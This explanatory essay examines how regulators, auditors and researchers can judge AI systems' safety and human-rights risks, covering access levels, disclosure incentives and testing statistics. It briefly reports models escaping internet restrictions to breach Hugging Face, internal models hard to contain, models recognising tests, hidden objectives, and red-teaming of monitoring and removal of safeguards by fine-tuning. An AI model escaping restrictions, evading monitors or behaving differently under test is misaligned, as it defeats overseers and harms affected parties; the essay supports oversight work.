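# External assessability of AI systems: how outsiders can judge safety and human-rights risks

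## What external assessability means

External assessability is the degree to which an outsider can reach a well-founded judgement of the risks of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. An outsider is anyone who neither built the system nor answers to the company that did, such as a regulator, public testing institute, auditor, academic or journalist. Most AI systems are built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what the model will do just by reading them. Judging its risks therefore requires tests, records and testimony from the people who made it. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold most of that evidence for the most capable ("frontier") models.

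Companies routinely let financial auditors examine their books. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers should accept a similar arrangement, in which independent experts see confidential material and publish conclusions that everyone else can rely on. Some lawmakers have begun to require audits. Illinois's SB 315, discussed in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. How much such an auditor can find out depends on how assessable the system is.

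### System, assessor and question

How assessable an AI system is depends on who is assessing it and what they want to find out. If outsiders can query a chatbot but cannot inspect its internals, a researcher who suspects that it gives women worse career advice can send it thousands of pairs of messages that differ only in a name and compare the replies. With enough pairs, the answer will be fairly solid. The replies would tell the same researcher much less about whether the chatbot has a hidden objective, meaning a goal that training instilled and that its ordinary replies do not reveal, because a model with such a goal and a model without one may answer most messages alike. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an experiment in which a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only send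 queries did not.

In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) give a relational definition of this kind for transparency. A system is transparent to a person in a given role to the degree that it can answer the questions that role gives them reason to ask. They apply this definition to an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to adopt. The tool's design gives a clear answer to the question "Does the tool use my CV in scoring me?" (it does not). But the only answer to "How does the tool score free-text answers?" is the label on that step, because their model of the system doesn't include the step's inner workings.

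This account leaves out two requirements of external assessability. Assessors must be able to use the information they reach, and they must allow for the possibility that somebody has arranged the evidence. Brännström and colleagues ask whether an answer exists and whether the role can reach it, but deliberately set aside whether the person can make sense of it. An assessor who receives a model's full weights but has no computers to run them on still cannot judge the model. A highly assessable system may also turn out to be dangerous, while outsiders would have no good grounds for calling an opaque system harmless even if it were.

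### Transparency, explainability, auditability and accountability

Writers on AI policy use several related terms with overlapping definitions. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a paper on software auditing, for example, defines accountability partly as "being assessable by a third party". The terms are worth distinguishing because a system can have any one of these properties and still leave an outsider unable to judge its risks.

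Transparency means that information about a system is public. The social network X was unusually transparent when it published much of the code that selects posts for its users, first in 2023 and again in 2025. X described the 2023 release as a way for third parties to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) tested that claim by tracing each decision behind the finished timeline back through some 615,000 lines of code. It found 13 dead ends, where the running code depends on a model, list or setting that X did not release. The code contains 30 weights for ranking posts, but they all default to zero and the real values are set elsewhere, so a reader can learn that the system predicts likes and replies but not which of them raise a post's ranking.

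Assessability does not require transparency, because an auditor can examine secret material and publish only the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues think some details should stay secret, such as those that would help an attacker.

Explainability concerns reasons. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on AI in the public sector, distinguishes explaining a single decision from explaining the design choices and procedures behind the whole system. The municipal recruitment tool provides much of the first kind of explanation. It interviews applicants by chat and gives the recruiter a score for each question, so the recruiter can say why one applicant ranks above another. But human evaluators score a minority of applicants in place of the software, and the output doesn't show which ones. An outside body therefore couldn't separate the two groups to check whether the people and the software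 treat applicants alike.

In its narrow sense, auditability means that records exist for someone to check. Anthropic monitors the AI agents that work inside the company (agents are models that carry out tasks with some independence). The monitoring system is auditable in this sense because it gives an auditor plenty to examine. But until March 2026, outside evaluators had mostly tested frontier models through an external interface, and they could barely assess how well the monitoring withstood attack. That month, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, placed a staff member at Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that the exercise found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

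*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability more broadly, as the capacity of a system and the processes around it to undergo independent evaluation against predefined standards. This is close to external assessability, but it requires existing standards, which many questions about frontier models lack. It also treats auditability mainly as a characteristic of the system, regardless of who is evaluating it.

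Accountability concerns who must answer for the result. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) assigns responsibility to developers for design flaws, to deployers for inappropriate uses, and to users for mistakes in operation. In the municipality, the hiring manager was formally responsible for each appointment even before any AI was considered. But the people who drew up the shortlist combined scores with their broader impressions of the applicants, and nobody formally recorded the grounds. An appeals body would therefore have had little to examine, even though a rejected applicant could name the responsible official.

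### Who holds the knowledge, and at what stage

The developer is the organisation that trains a model, controls its weights and records, and employs the people who remember why they made particular choices. The deployer, such as a welfare office or an employer, uses the system on people and knows whom it affects, what staff do with its output and what happens when someone complains. One company can be both, and the Ada Lovelace Institute has pointed out that development itself is often spread along a supply chain. A rights-holder is a person whose human rights the system may affect, whether or not that person ever uses it. Rights-holders know what happened to them, but sometimes don't know that software was involved. In the recruitment case, an applicant would see a total score, the recruiter would see the score for each question, and presumably only the developer could tell which scores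 came from a human. The assessor starts without any of this information and has to get it from the others.

The thing being assessed also changes over a system's life. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model, and often trains it further to shape its behaviour. Staff then use the model for research, programming and the company's own operations, often well before the public hears of it, and some models are never released. Deployment brings customers, new data and unplanned uses. Outside evaluators of frontier models have mostly examined a checkpoint shortly before release, which leaves out internal use and everything that happens later. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only after deployment, as data shift and users adapt. Brundage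 and colleagues estimate that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing the model and the software around it.

### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for what an assessor may see come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and added "outside-the-box". The last column below draws mainly on Vadlamani and colleagues and describes common practice, with many exceptions.

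| Access | What the assessor gets | What it makes possible | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Test questions; hand-written attempts to make the model fail | Outside researchers, civil society, users |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as output probabilities or reasoning traces | Attacks that use the probabilities as a guide | Third-party auditors, some regulators |
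| White-box | Weights, architecture and internal activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer) | Study of internal mechanisms; further training to bring out dormant abilities | The developer's own teams, occasionally regulators |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, internal test results, logs, staff | Checks on data and methods; better-aimed tests | The developer's own teams, embedded evaluators during their stay |

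Outside-the-box access is separate from white-box access rather than a level above it. An assessor can have a model's weights without knowing anything about its training data, and can also read every log without any access to the model itself.

The line between black-box and grey-box access is somewhat unsettled. Brundage and colleagues class access to a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model produces before its final answer, as grey-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sometimes includes it under black-box, so "black-box testing" can refer to two rather different exercises. That paper also treats information about the model and the time available as separate parts of access. Time is often short. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body,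 each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Goyal and colleagues add data and computing power, and find that more of these can sometimes make up for a more limited view of the model.

### Safety risk and human-rights risk

A safety risk is the risk that a system causes significant harm, either by accident or through misuse. One such accident happened during internal testing at OpenAI, when the company's models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

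A human-rights risk is the risk that using a system denies people something they have a right to, such as equal treatment, privacy or a fair hearing. Courts in the United States have used COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool's false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different test of fairness, calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, the opposing analyses could rest on the same data. More access to the tool would not have settled the dispute without a decision about what equal treatment requires.

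Safety and human-rights risks overlap a good deal. Brundage and colleagues count bias as a cause of accidents and count threats to users' privacy as security failures, and either can violate a right. A medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice mainly to speakers of one language would be both a safety problem and a discrimination problem.

Safety and human-rights risks differ most clearly when a system works exactly as its makers intended. Bekavac and Mayer found a label in X's code for each post's political leaning, and a function, off by default, that logs how many left, right and neutral posts the system showed each user. If X turned the function on, nothing would malfunction, but the inference about identifiable users would come close to what EU data protection law treats as specially sensitive. This is roughly why ECNL, in *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights* (2021),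 urged the European Commission to start from the rights at stake rather than from operational risk. Averages also matter less for human-rights risks, because a low overall error rate does not excuse wrongly turning someone down. Deployers and the people affected hold much of the evidence, so testing a model will not produce it.

Policy debates tend to treat safety and human-rights risks separately. A California Assembly committee document contrasts the "concrete, common risks" of automated decision systems, such as discrimination and wrongful denials, with the dangers of frontier models, including help with biological weapons. There is a real danger that outside assessors will focus on one set of risks and neglect the other. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could leave out the harms that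 most affect people.

### Four conditions for a well-founded outside judgement

How well an outsider can assess an AI system depends on four conditions: enough access, evidence the assessor can trust, independence from the developer, and the authority to obtain access and act on findings.

How much access is enough depends on the question, as the chatbot example suggests. Even extensive access does not guarantee trustworthy evidence. The model tested must be the one in use, its reported answers must be genuine, and it must behave in the test as it does elsewhere. Publishing code does not solve this problem, because outsiders cannot confirm that the company runs the code it published. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) offers a workable standard for independence, under which the assessor is "reasonably disinterested" in the result and faces no constraints on what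 to investigate or how to describe the findings.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest published framework, built on power, access, adequacy and independence. Its cases show how easily an evaluator can meet some of these conditions without the others. In an international testing exercise in 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Across this exercise, two others and twelve African projects, evaluators who designed tests but did not control the computers, funding or model access behind them had partial independence at most. The framework does not cover legal protections for auditors, which directly affect their authority.

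External assessment needs the authority both to obtain evidence and to have problems fixed. The EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators demand that very large platforms explain the design and logic of their recommender systems. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X 120 million euros for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access to data. METR's evaluator had no such power and worked at Anthropic by agreement with the company. In an arrangement of that kind, according to Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments, a serious finding might go to no one in particular, to a senior employee responsible for safety, to an oversight body such as the board, or to a government. The developer still decides what to do about the finding unless it reaches a government with the power to act.

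## Why complex systems may leave developers with most of the knowledge of risk

The claim that complexity concentrates knowledge of risk in developers rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can work out how a complex system will behave from its public description.
2. The best evidence of its behaviour arises inside the developer, in training records, internal tests, logs and models that the public never sees.
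3. Outsiders cannot cheaply produce the same evidence for themselves.
4. Developers choose what to disclose and may gain by staying silent.

If all four hold, an outsider judging a system depends heavily on what its developer decides to reveal. Complexity only partly explains this. It is why anyone needs tests and records, but if a developer published all its records, outsiders would know about as much as insiders, however complex the system was.

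### What complexity hides, and from whom

A reader could not tell from even a full specification of a model's architecture whether the model can help someone plan a cyberattack, and many companies publish much less than that. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 questions about what they disclose. In the latest edition, from December 2025, six of the 13 companies earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and components. The six were Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

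One objection is that developers don't understand their models either. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, thought that even a developer who tried hard would be unlikely to find every important flaw, because the range of possible behaviour is so large. They added that users had discovered many abilities only after release, by trying new prompts or connecting a model to other software. This still seems true of much stronger models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reported that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers.

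Even when nobody at the company knows why a model behaves oddly, the company is much better placed than an outsider to find out. Its staff can compare checkpoints, look up what data the model was trained on, and repeat part of the training with one thing changed.

In the system around the model, however, complexity tends to spread knowledge among several parties. Vadlamani and colleagues describe modern systems as pipelines of several models, data sources and other software, in which a failure may come from how the parts fit together. Suppose a welfare office uses an assistant that a contractor built on a developer's model and connected to a benefits database. If the assistant wrongly suspends someone's payments, the cause might be the model's misreading of a letter, the contractor's instructions or an out-of-date record. The developer might see the text that passed through its model. The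 contractor knows the instructions, the office knows about the complaint, and the claimant knows that the letter was genuine. Adding agents that use other companies' tools would divide the knowledge further.

Organisations are complex too. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, so a good test of a model can miss a danger in how the company is run. An outsider cannot tell from using a chatbot whether managers shortened its safety tests or who has access to the weights. The company's leaders may not know either. Several employees of frontier companies told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the safety risks were.

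*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. It cites research which found that the industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious problems persisted under formally correct procedures. A developer may therefore know of a risk only in the sense that one engineer knows of it, or that it is recorded in a log nobody has read.

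### Evidence that arises inside the developer

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, listed the information that developers could report to governments and other experts. It includes:

- the data, computing power, objectives and human feedback behind current and upcoming training runs
- the results of internal and external safety tests
- incidents, including "near misses" in which no harm resulted
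- signs of dangerous abilities, such as deception or help with biological weapons
- safeguards, and the occasions when they failed or staff did not use them.

Developers produce most of the evidence about a model's risks as a by-product of building it. Outsiders can collect some evidence without the developer's help, but only of certain kinds. Kolt and colleagues noted that the public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harm from deployed systems, not near misses or anticipated risks.

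Developers may record far more incidents than are reported publicly. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were reported to be investigating tens of thousands of incidents (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). Public counts measure something different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that someone who relied on public reports would see a small part of what goes wrong.

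Transparency scores also suggest that developers may hold most of the knowledge of risk. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides its 100 indicators into three groups. Companies averaged 9.2 out of 34 points on what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 13.8 out of 30 on the model and its release, and 17.8 out of 36 on its use and oversight. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 points for inputs. Companies scored highest on matters that users need to know about or that the law covers, such as which uses they prohibit.

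Scores were also low for the effects of models after release, but this is weaker evidence that developers are withholding information, because deployers and the people affected hold much of that knowledge. The claim that the best evidence comes from inside the developer is therefore stronger for a model's origins, abilities and failures in testing than for its effects on people's lives.

### Models that never leave the company

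An internal-only model is one that a developer uses or tests but has not released. Outsiders cannot query it, so they cannot do even black-box testing unless the developer gives them access.

According to Mills's sources, Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones that have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The sources are anonymous, and some may have wanted to influence a debate inside their companies. But there is public evidence that such models exist and are strong. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and unreleased models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements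 that could slow its releases.

This gap may grow if companies do not release models that can carry out AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 interviewed researchers who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only 20% expected a public release. The sample is small, and some participants pointed to pressures against keeping models internal, including revenue from selling them and leaks by employees. One participant expected companies to keep a large model for themselves and train cheaper ones to imitate it (distillation). Outsiders who tested a cheaper model would then be studying a weaker copy of the most important one.

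Releasing a model publicly doesn't give outsiders full knowledge of its risks, because the company may use the same model differently internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore distinguishes internally deployed models from unreleased models, though the two groups overlap. Internally deployed models do privileged work, such as AI research, safety testing or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not the public can also use them. Outsiders don't know how much autonomy the company gives these models or what controls surround them. With unreleased models, outsiders also don't know what the model can do, and so how much damage a thief could cause with it.

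When a company releases a product, customers and journalists can expose problems, which the company often then fixes. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that this check is missing when a company uses an AI system only internally, and that regulators then face a circular problem. They need information to oversee a system they may not know exists, but only oversight could compel the company to provide that information.

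### What it costs to produce the evidence again

Outsiders would not need a developer's records if they could repeat its work. They can do so for many questions about released models, for example by sending a chatbot paired messages to test it for bias. Repeating the developer's own safety tests is harder. Wan and colleagues count a test as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and prompts, and none of the 13 companies met that standard for tests of its models' safeguards. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the questions may score well from memory, so outsiders who can't check the overlap don't know what a good score means. Rebuilding the model to find out would require the training data and computing power, the two inputs that companies describe least.

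Outsiders have found faults that insiders missed, as METR did when it tested Anthropic's monitoring by attacking it. This is strong evidence that developers are not the only ones with the skill to assess their systems. But METR's evaluator was working inside the company, and it is hard to see how anyone could have done the same from outside. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and products. When developers grant more access, they usually do so through one-off contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Access to the evidence therefore seems more concentrated among developers than the skill to assess it.

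AI is reducing the effort that some outside work takes. Wan and colleagues built an AI agent to search for information about the six companies that had not sent them a report, and compared its results with their own. On average, the agent missed information on 8 indicators per company that the human team had found, and found additional information on 13. The human search had taken weeks. Experts still had to check everything the agent found, because some of it looked relevant but wasn't.

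The gains were also uneven. The agent did best on usage policies and similar matters, where companies scatter information across many pages. On data, computing power and other inputs, it found extra information for at most one indicator per company. A better agent might read the long technical documents more carefully, but it could not find information in public pages that a company never published. Agents that run tests could help more if they have access to a model.

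Outsiders can do white-box research on models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated in September that open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months, so outsiders can study models nearly as capable as the best closed products. Some of what they learn about how these models fail will carry over to closed models, but they can't learn from this research whether a particular closed model has a particular fault. The estimate also covers only closed models that companies have released, so open models are presumably further behind the strongest internal-only model.

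### Reasons to stay silent

Developers differ widely in what they disclose. Wan and colleagues gave IBM 95 points out of 100, the highest score in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each and the average was 40.69. IBM earned every point for disclosing inputs and Mistral earned none, a gap that is hard to explain by the technology itself. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how much each company prioritizes transparency. Customers probably matter too, since the three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), all scored in the middle, possibly because each wanted to avoid a bad score but saw little to gain from a good one.

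The average in 2024 was 58, but the two years' scores are not directly comparable because the team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. A better sign that companies have become less forthcoming is that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. AI21 Labs also published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was one of the top scorers.

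Companies facing copyright lawsuits have good reason not to list their training data, and those spending billions on computing may regard the details as a competitive advantage. Liability can also discourage disclosure, because a published warning may show that a company knew about a danger. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legal "safe harbours" to protect companies that report risks early.

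A warning might even increase the danger it describes. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn defenders about a dangerous ability only after seeing verifiable evidence of it. A rival that hears the warning learns that the laboratory has made progress and may invest sooner. In the model, paying laboratories to report produces more warnings but also makes each one more likely to speed up a rival. Voluntary warnings still reduce the expected risk of an accident if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent one that would hurt it too, so Ding does not conclude that silence is better.

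In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged an incident of unintended AI behaviour involving a German wiki. It had known about the incident for weeks and kept it secret while dealing with the fallout from the Hugging Face breach, according to *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. OpenAI then promised a framework for disclosing such events. The EU code of practice it had signed sets deadlines, but none for an event of this kind, according to Constantin's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026).

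### Why voluntary disclosure need not cure the problem

Silence can backfire on a company if outsiders assume the worst. Suppose everyone knows the company has evidence about itself, outsiders can verify whatever it discloses, and disclosure costs nothing. Grossman and Milgrom showed in 1981 that outsiders' scepticism then pushes the company to disclose everything but the very worst news, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) recounts. This is usually called unravelling.

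Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains this reasoning with students' grades, but it also applies to risk. Suppose each developer's system has a risk between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and at first only developers with a risk below 0.1 publish their evidence. The average risk among the silent developers is then 0.55, so outsiders will assume that figure for anyone who stays silent. Every developer between 0.1 and 0.55 now does better by publishing. Once they do, the average among the silent developers rises to 0.775, which gives more of them a reason to publish. This continues until only the riskiest developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

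Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. In his model, a manager may have no information and cannot prove that he has none. Outsiders can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so managers with bad news can stay silent without being identified.

Let the chance that a developer has evidence be one half. A developer that has it will publish if its risk is lower than the figure outsiders assume for silent developers. Call that figure *t*. The silent group then has two parts. Half of all developers have no evidence, and their average risk is ½. A further share, (1 − *t*)/2, have evidence of a risk above *t*, and their average risk is (1 + *t*)/2. The figure that outsiders assume has to equal the average over the whole silent group:

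*t* = [½ × ½ + (1 − *t*)/2 × (1 + *t*)/2] ÷ [½ + (1 − *t*)/2]

This simplifies to *t*² − 4*t* + 2 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Informed developers publish evidence of a risk below this level, and the riskiest 41% of them stay silent. Outsiders assume a risk of 0.59 for every silent developer, but the informed ones have an average risk of 0.79. Developers with no evidence lose out, because their average risk is only 0.5.

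The result depends a good deal on how likely outsiders think the developer is to have evidence. If they put the chance at 90% rather than 50%, the threshold rises to about 0.76 and only the riskiest 24% of informed developers stay silent. It would therefore help outsiders to know which tests a company has run, even if they never saw the results, but at present they often don't know. For example, when no company discloses the overlap between its training data and its test questions, outsiders can't tell which companies measured it.

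All this applies an economic model of managers and investors to AI developers. The numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for real companies. The model makes several assumptions, some of which fit AI poorly:

- **A developer has complete evidence or none.** In reality it has many results of varying quality and can publish a favourable selection. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes models of this kind, in which unravelling also fails, because outsiders don't know how much evidence there is and the company can't prove that it has no more.
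- **The chance of having evidence is fixed, and everyone knows it.** A developer can decide not to run a test whose result it might regret. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) studies senders who choose privately whether to learn anything, and Anderljung and colleagues warned that developers may have incentives to "put blinders on".
- **A developer can withhold evidence but not falsify it.** Anderljung and colleagues recall that tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm and made fraudulent claims about safety for about fifty years. Outsiders who cannot check a safety claim face the same danger.
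- **Disclosure costs nothing.** Lawsuits and rivals make it costly, and a cost can stop unravelling by itself. Even if everybody knew that developers had evidence, a cost equal to 0.1 on the risk scale would keep the riskiest 20% silent.
- **A developer wants only to look as safe as possible today.** Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict, perhaps to earn a reputation for candour or to avoid being sued for hiding it. AI companies may have similar motives, and some of their staff care about safety for its own sake.
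- **Outsiders know the range of possible risks and draw the right conclusion from silence.** Many users will draw no conclusion at all, which makes silence safer for the developer.

Most of these corrections imply that developers are more likely to stay silent than the simple model predicts. Concern for reputation makes them more likely to disclose, and may sometimes outweigh the other factors. Developers will probably volunteer a lot of good news and some bad news, but outsiders won't know how much bad news remains undisclosed.

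### One model, first closed and then open

If a developer sells access to a model through its own website for a year and then publishes the weights, any change in what outsiders can learn comes from the release, because the model stays the same.

| Evidence | While the model is closed | After release of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to chosen questions | Outsiders can test, on the developer's terms | Outsiders can test a fixed copy as often as they can afford |
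| Internal mechanisms and dormant abilities | Only the developer and anyone it admits can study them | Anyone with the skill and computers can study them |
| Training data, training code and earlier checkpoints | Known to the developer | Usually still known only to the developer |
| Internal test results, near misses and reasons for decisions | Known to the developer | Still known only to the developer |
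| Use and effects | The developer sees queries; deployers and affected people see effects | Whoever runs each copy sees queries; deployers and affected people see effects |
| Stronger unreleased models | Known to the developer | Still known only to the developer |

The release would greatly weaken the claim that outsiders cannot cheaply produce the evidence. A university team would no longer need permission to test whether further training could bring out a dangerous ability. It could publish its method, and other teams could check the result on exactly the same model. The developer would keep a head start and perhaps more computing power, but it would no longer be the only one able to find out what this model can do.

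Publishing a model's weights would leave most of the model's history with its developer. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Stanford CRFM gives DeepSeek 32 points for transparency and Alibaba 26, although both publish their weights. Developers could release more. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code of a national model. But even a release that complete might leave out the failed experiments, a test with a worrying result that staff repeated until the model passed, and the emails in which they discussed it.

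The developer would also lose some knowledge if other people ran copies of the model on their own computers. It can check queries to its own service for signs of misuse, but it couldn't see queries to those copies. Nobody else would have a complete view either, because the records would be spread across thousands of organisations, most of which have no duty to share them.

The developer's private knowledge, then, is mainly of how it made the model, what it saw go wrong, and what it has built since. Outsiders could establish that the model gives dangerous advice without learning whether the company knew this at release. If the company had kept a stronger model for itself, outsiders could learn little from the published weights about what that model could do.

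## What an assessor can learn from each level of access

### What outputs alone can establish

An assessor who can only send inputs and read outputs can still measure how often a system does something. Suppose an employer's screening tool accepts or rejects applications, and an assessor wants to know how far apart its acceptance rates for women and men are. If she submits *n* applications from each group, and the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

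1.96 × √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ *n*)

The margin of error is widest when both rates are near one half. Reducing it to 2 percentage points then takes 1.96² × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² applications, or about 4,800, per group. A 1-point margin would take four times as many. If the tool accepts about a tenth of applicants, a 2-point margin takes about 1,700 per group.

Using pairs of applications that differ only in the name can reduce the number further. If the tool treats both applications alike in 90% of pairs and the gap is small, about 960 pairs give a 2-point margin, because only the other 10% add noise. But this measures the effect of the name, not the gap between real women and men, whose applications also differ in other ways.

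Rare failures take far more queries to detect. If an assessor runs *n* trials and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). For example, a system that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 95% confidence, 3,000 clean trials therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is still possible, and would mean a million failures over a billion uses. Showing with the same confidence that the system fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million clean trials, and someone would have to judge every output.

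These figures are valid only if the test inputs resemble real use. Suppose 2% of real conversations are in a language the assessor never tried, and the system fails in a tenth of them. Her 3,000 clean trials would provide no evidence about those failures, which would number two million in a billion conversations. The system must also stay the same throughout and behave as it would untested, which is doubtful for models that can recognise a test.

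Black-box testing is therefore better at proving that a problem exists than at ruling one out. If a system replies even once with working instructions for a crime, the assessor knows that it can produce them. If she sees only harmless replies, however many, she can't conclude that it is unable to produce them without assuming something about the inputs she didn't try.

### The case against relying on black-box audits

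Casper and colleagues largely started the current debate about access in 2024, when they argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. At the time, as far as the public knew, developers of leading models had let outside auditors do little more than query them. Some in the industry thought that was enough. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google had claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing.

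Besides the huge number of possible inputs, Casper and colleagues saw several other problems with testing a system only by querying it. An auditor who queries a finished product tests the model and its surrounding filters as one unit, so she can't tell which produced a refusal or how easily someone could bypass it. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because language models' explanations tend not to match their actual reasoning. A developer that knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

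One of three advantages of white-box access over querying is that an assessor can search for failures more effectively. With the weights, she can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the output (the gradient) and use it to find inputs that make the model fail. Without the weights, she has to guess, or develop an attack on an open model and hope it also works on the model she is assessing. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on open models.

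An assessor with the weights can also train a copy further. Researchers have shown that training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety measures. An assessor can use this method to learn what the model could do for someone who had removed those measures. This matters most if someone might steal the weights or if customers can train the model themselves.

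An assessor who can read a model's internal activations could also, in principle, find evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. Black-box tests can show only that it didn't pander in the cases tested. But if no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user seemed conservative or liberal, the model would have nothing to base the pandering on.

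In 2024 the case for deeper access was mostly an argument about what it makes possible. The evidence was good for attacks and further training but weaker for reading activations. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that the methods for reading activations were imperfect and that nobody had worked out how to analyse a large model thoroughly. They did not measure how much more often an auditor with the weights would reach the right conclusion.

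### Access levels AL1 to AL3

In a January 2026 paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues defined three levels of access for testing dangerous capabilities. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to do the work. Each higher level includes everything in the one below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, reasoning traces, training checkpoints, versions without safety training, a switch for the filters | The developer's standing instructions to the model, topics left out of the training data, how the safeguards work, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
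| AL2 | Output probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, further training on the assessor's own data | Settings for tools and data sources, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, the filters themselves | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days |

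Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant increases in ability, and AL3 for cases such as when a release decision depends on the result.

Even AL1 gives an assessor much more than a paying customer has. If a chatbot refuses to help with a dangerous experiment, a customer can't tell whether the model is unable to help or was trained to refuse. An assessor can check by putting the same question to a version without safety training.

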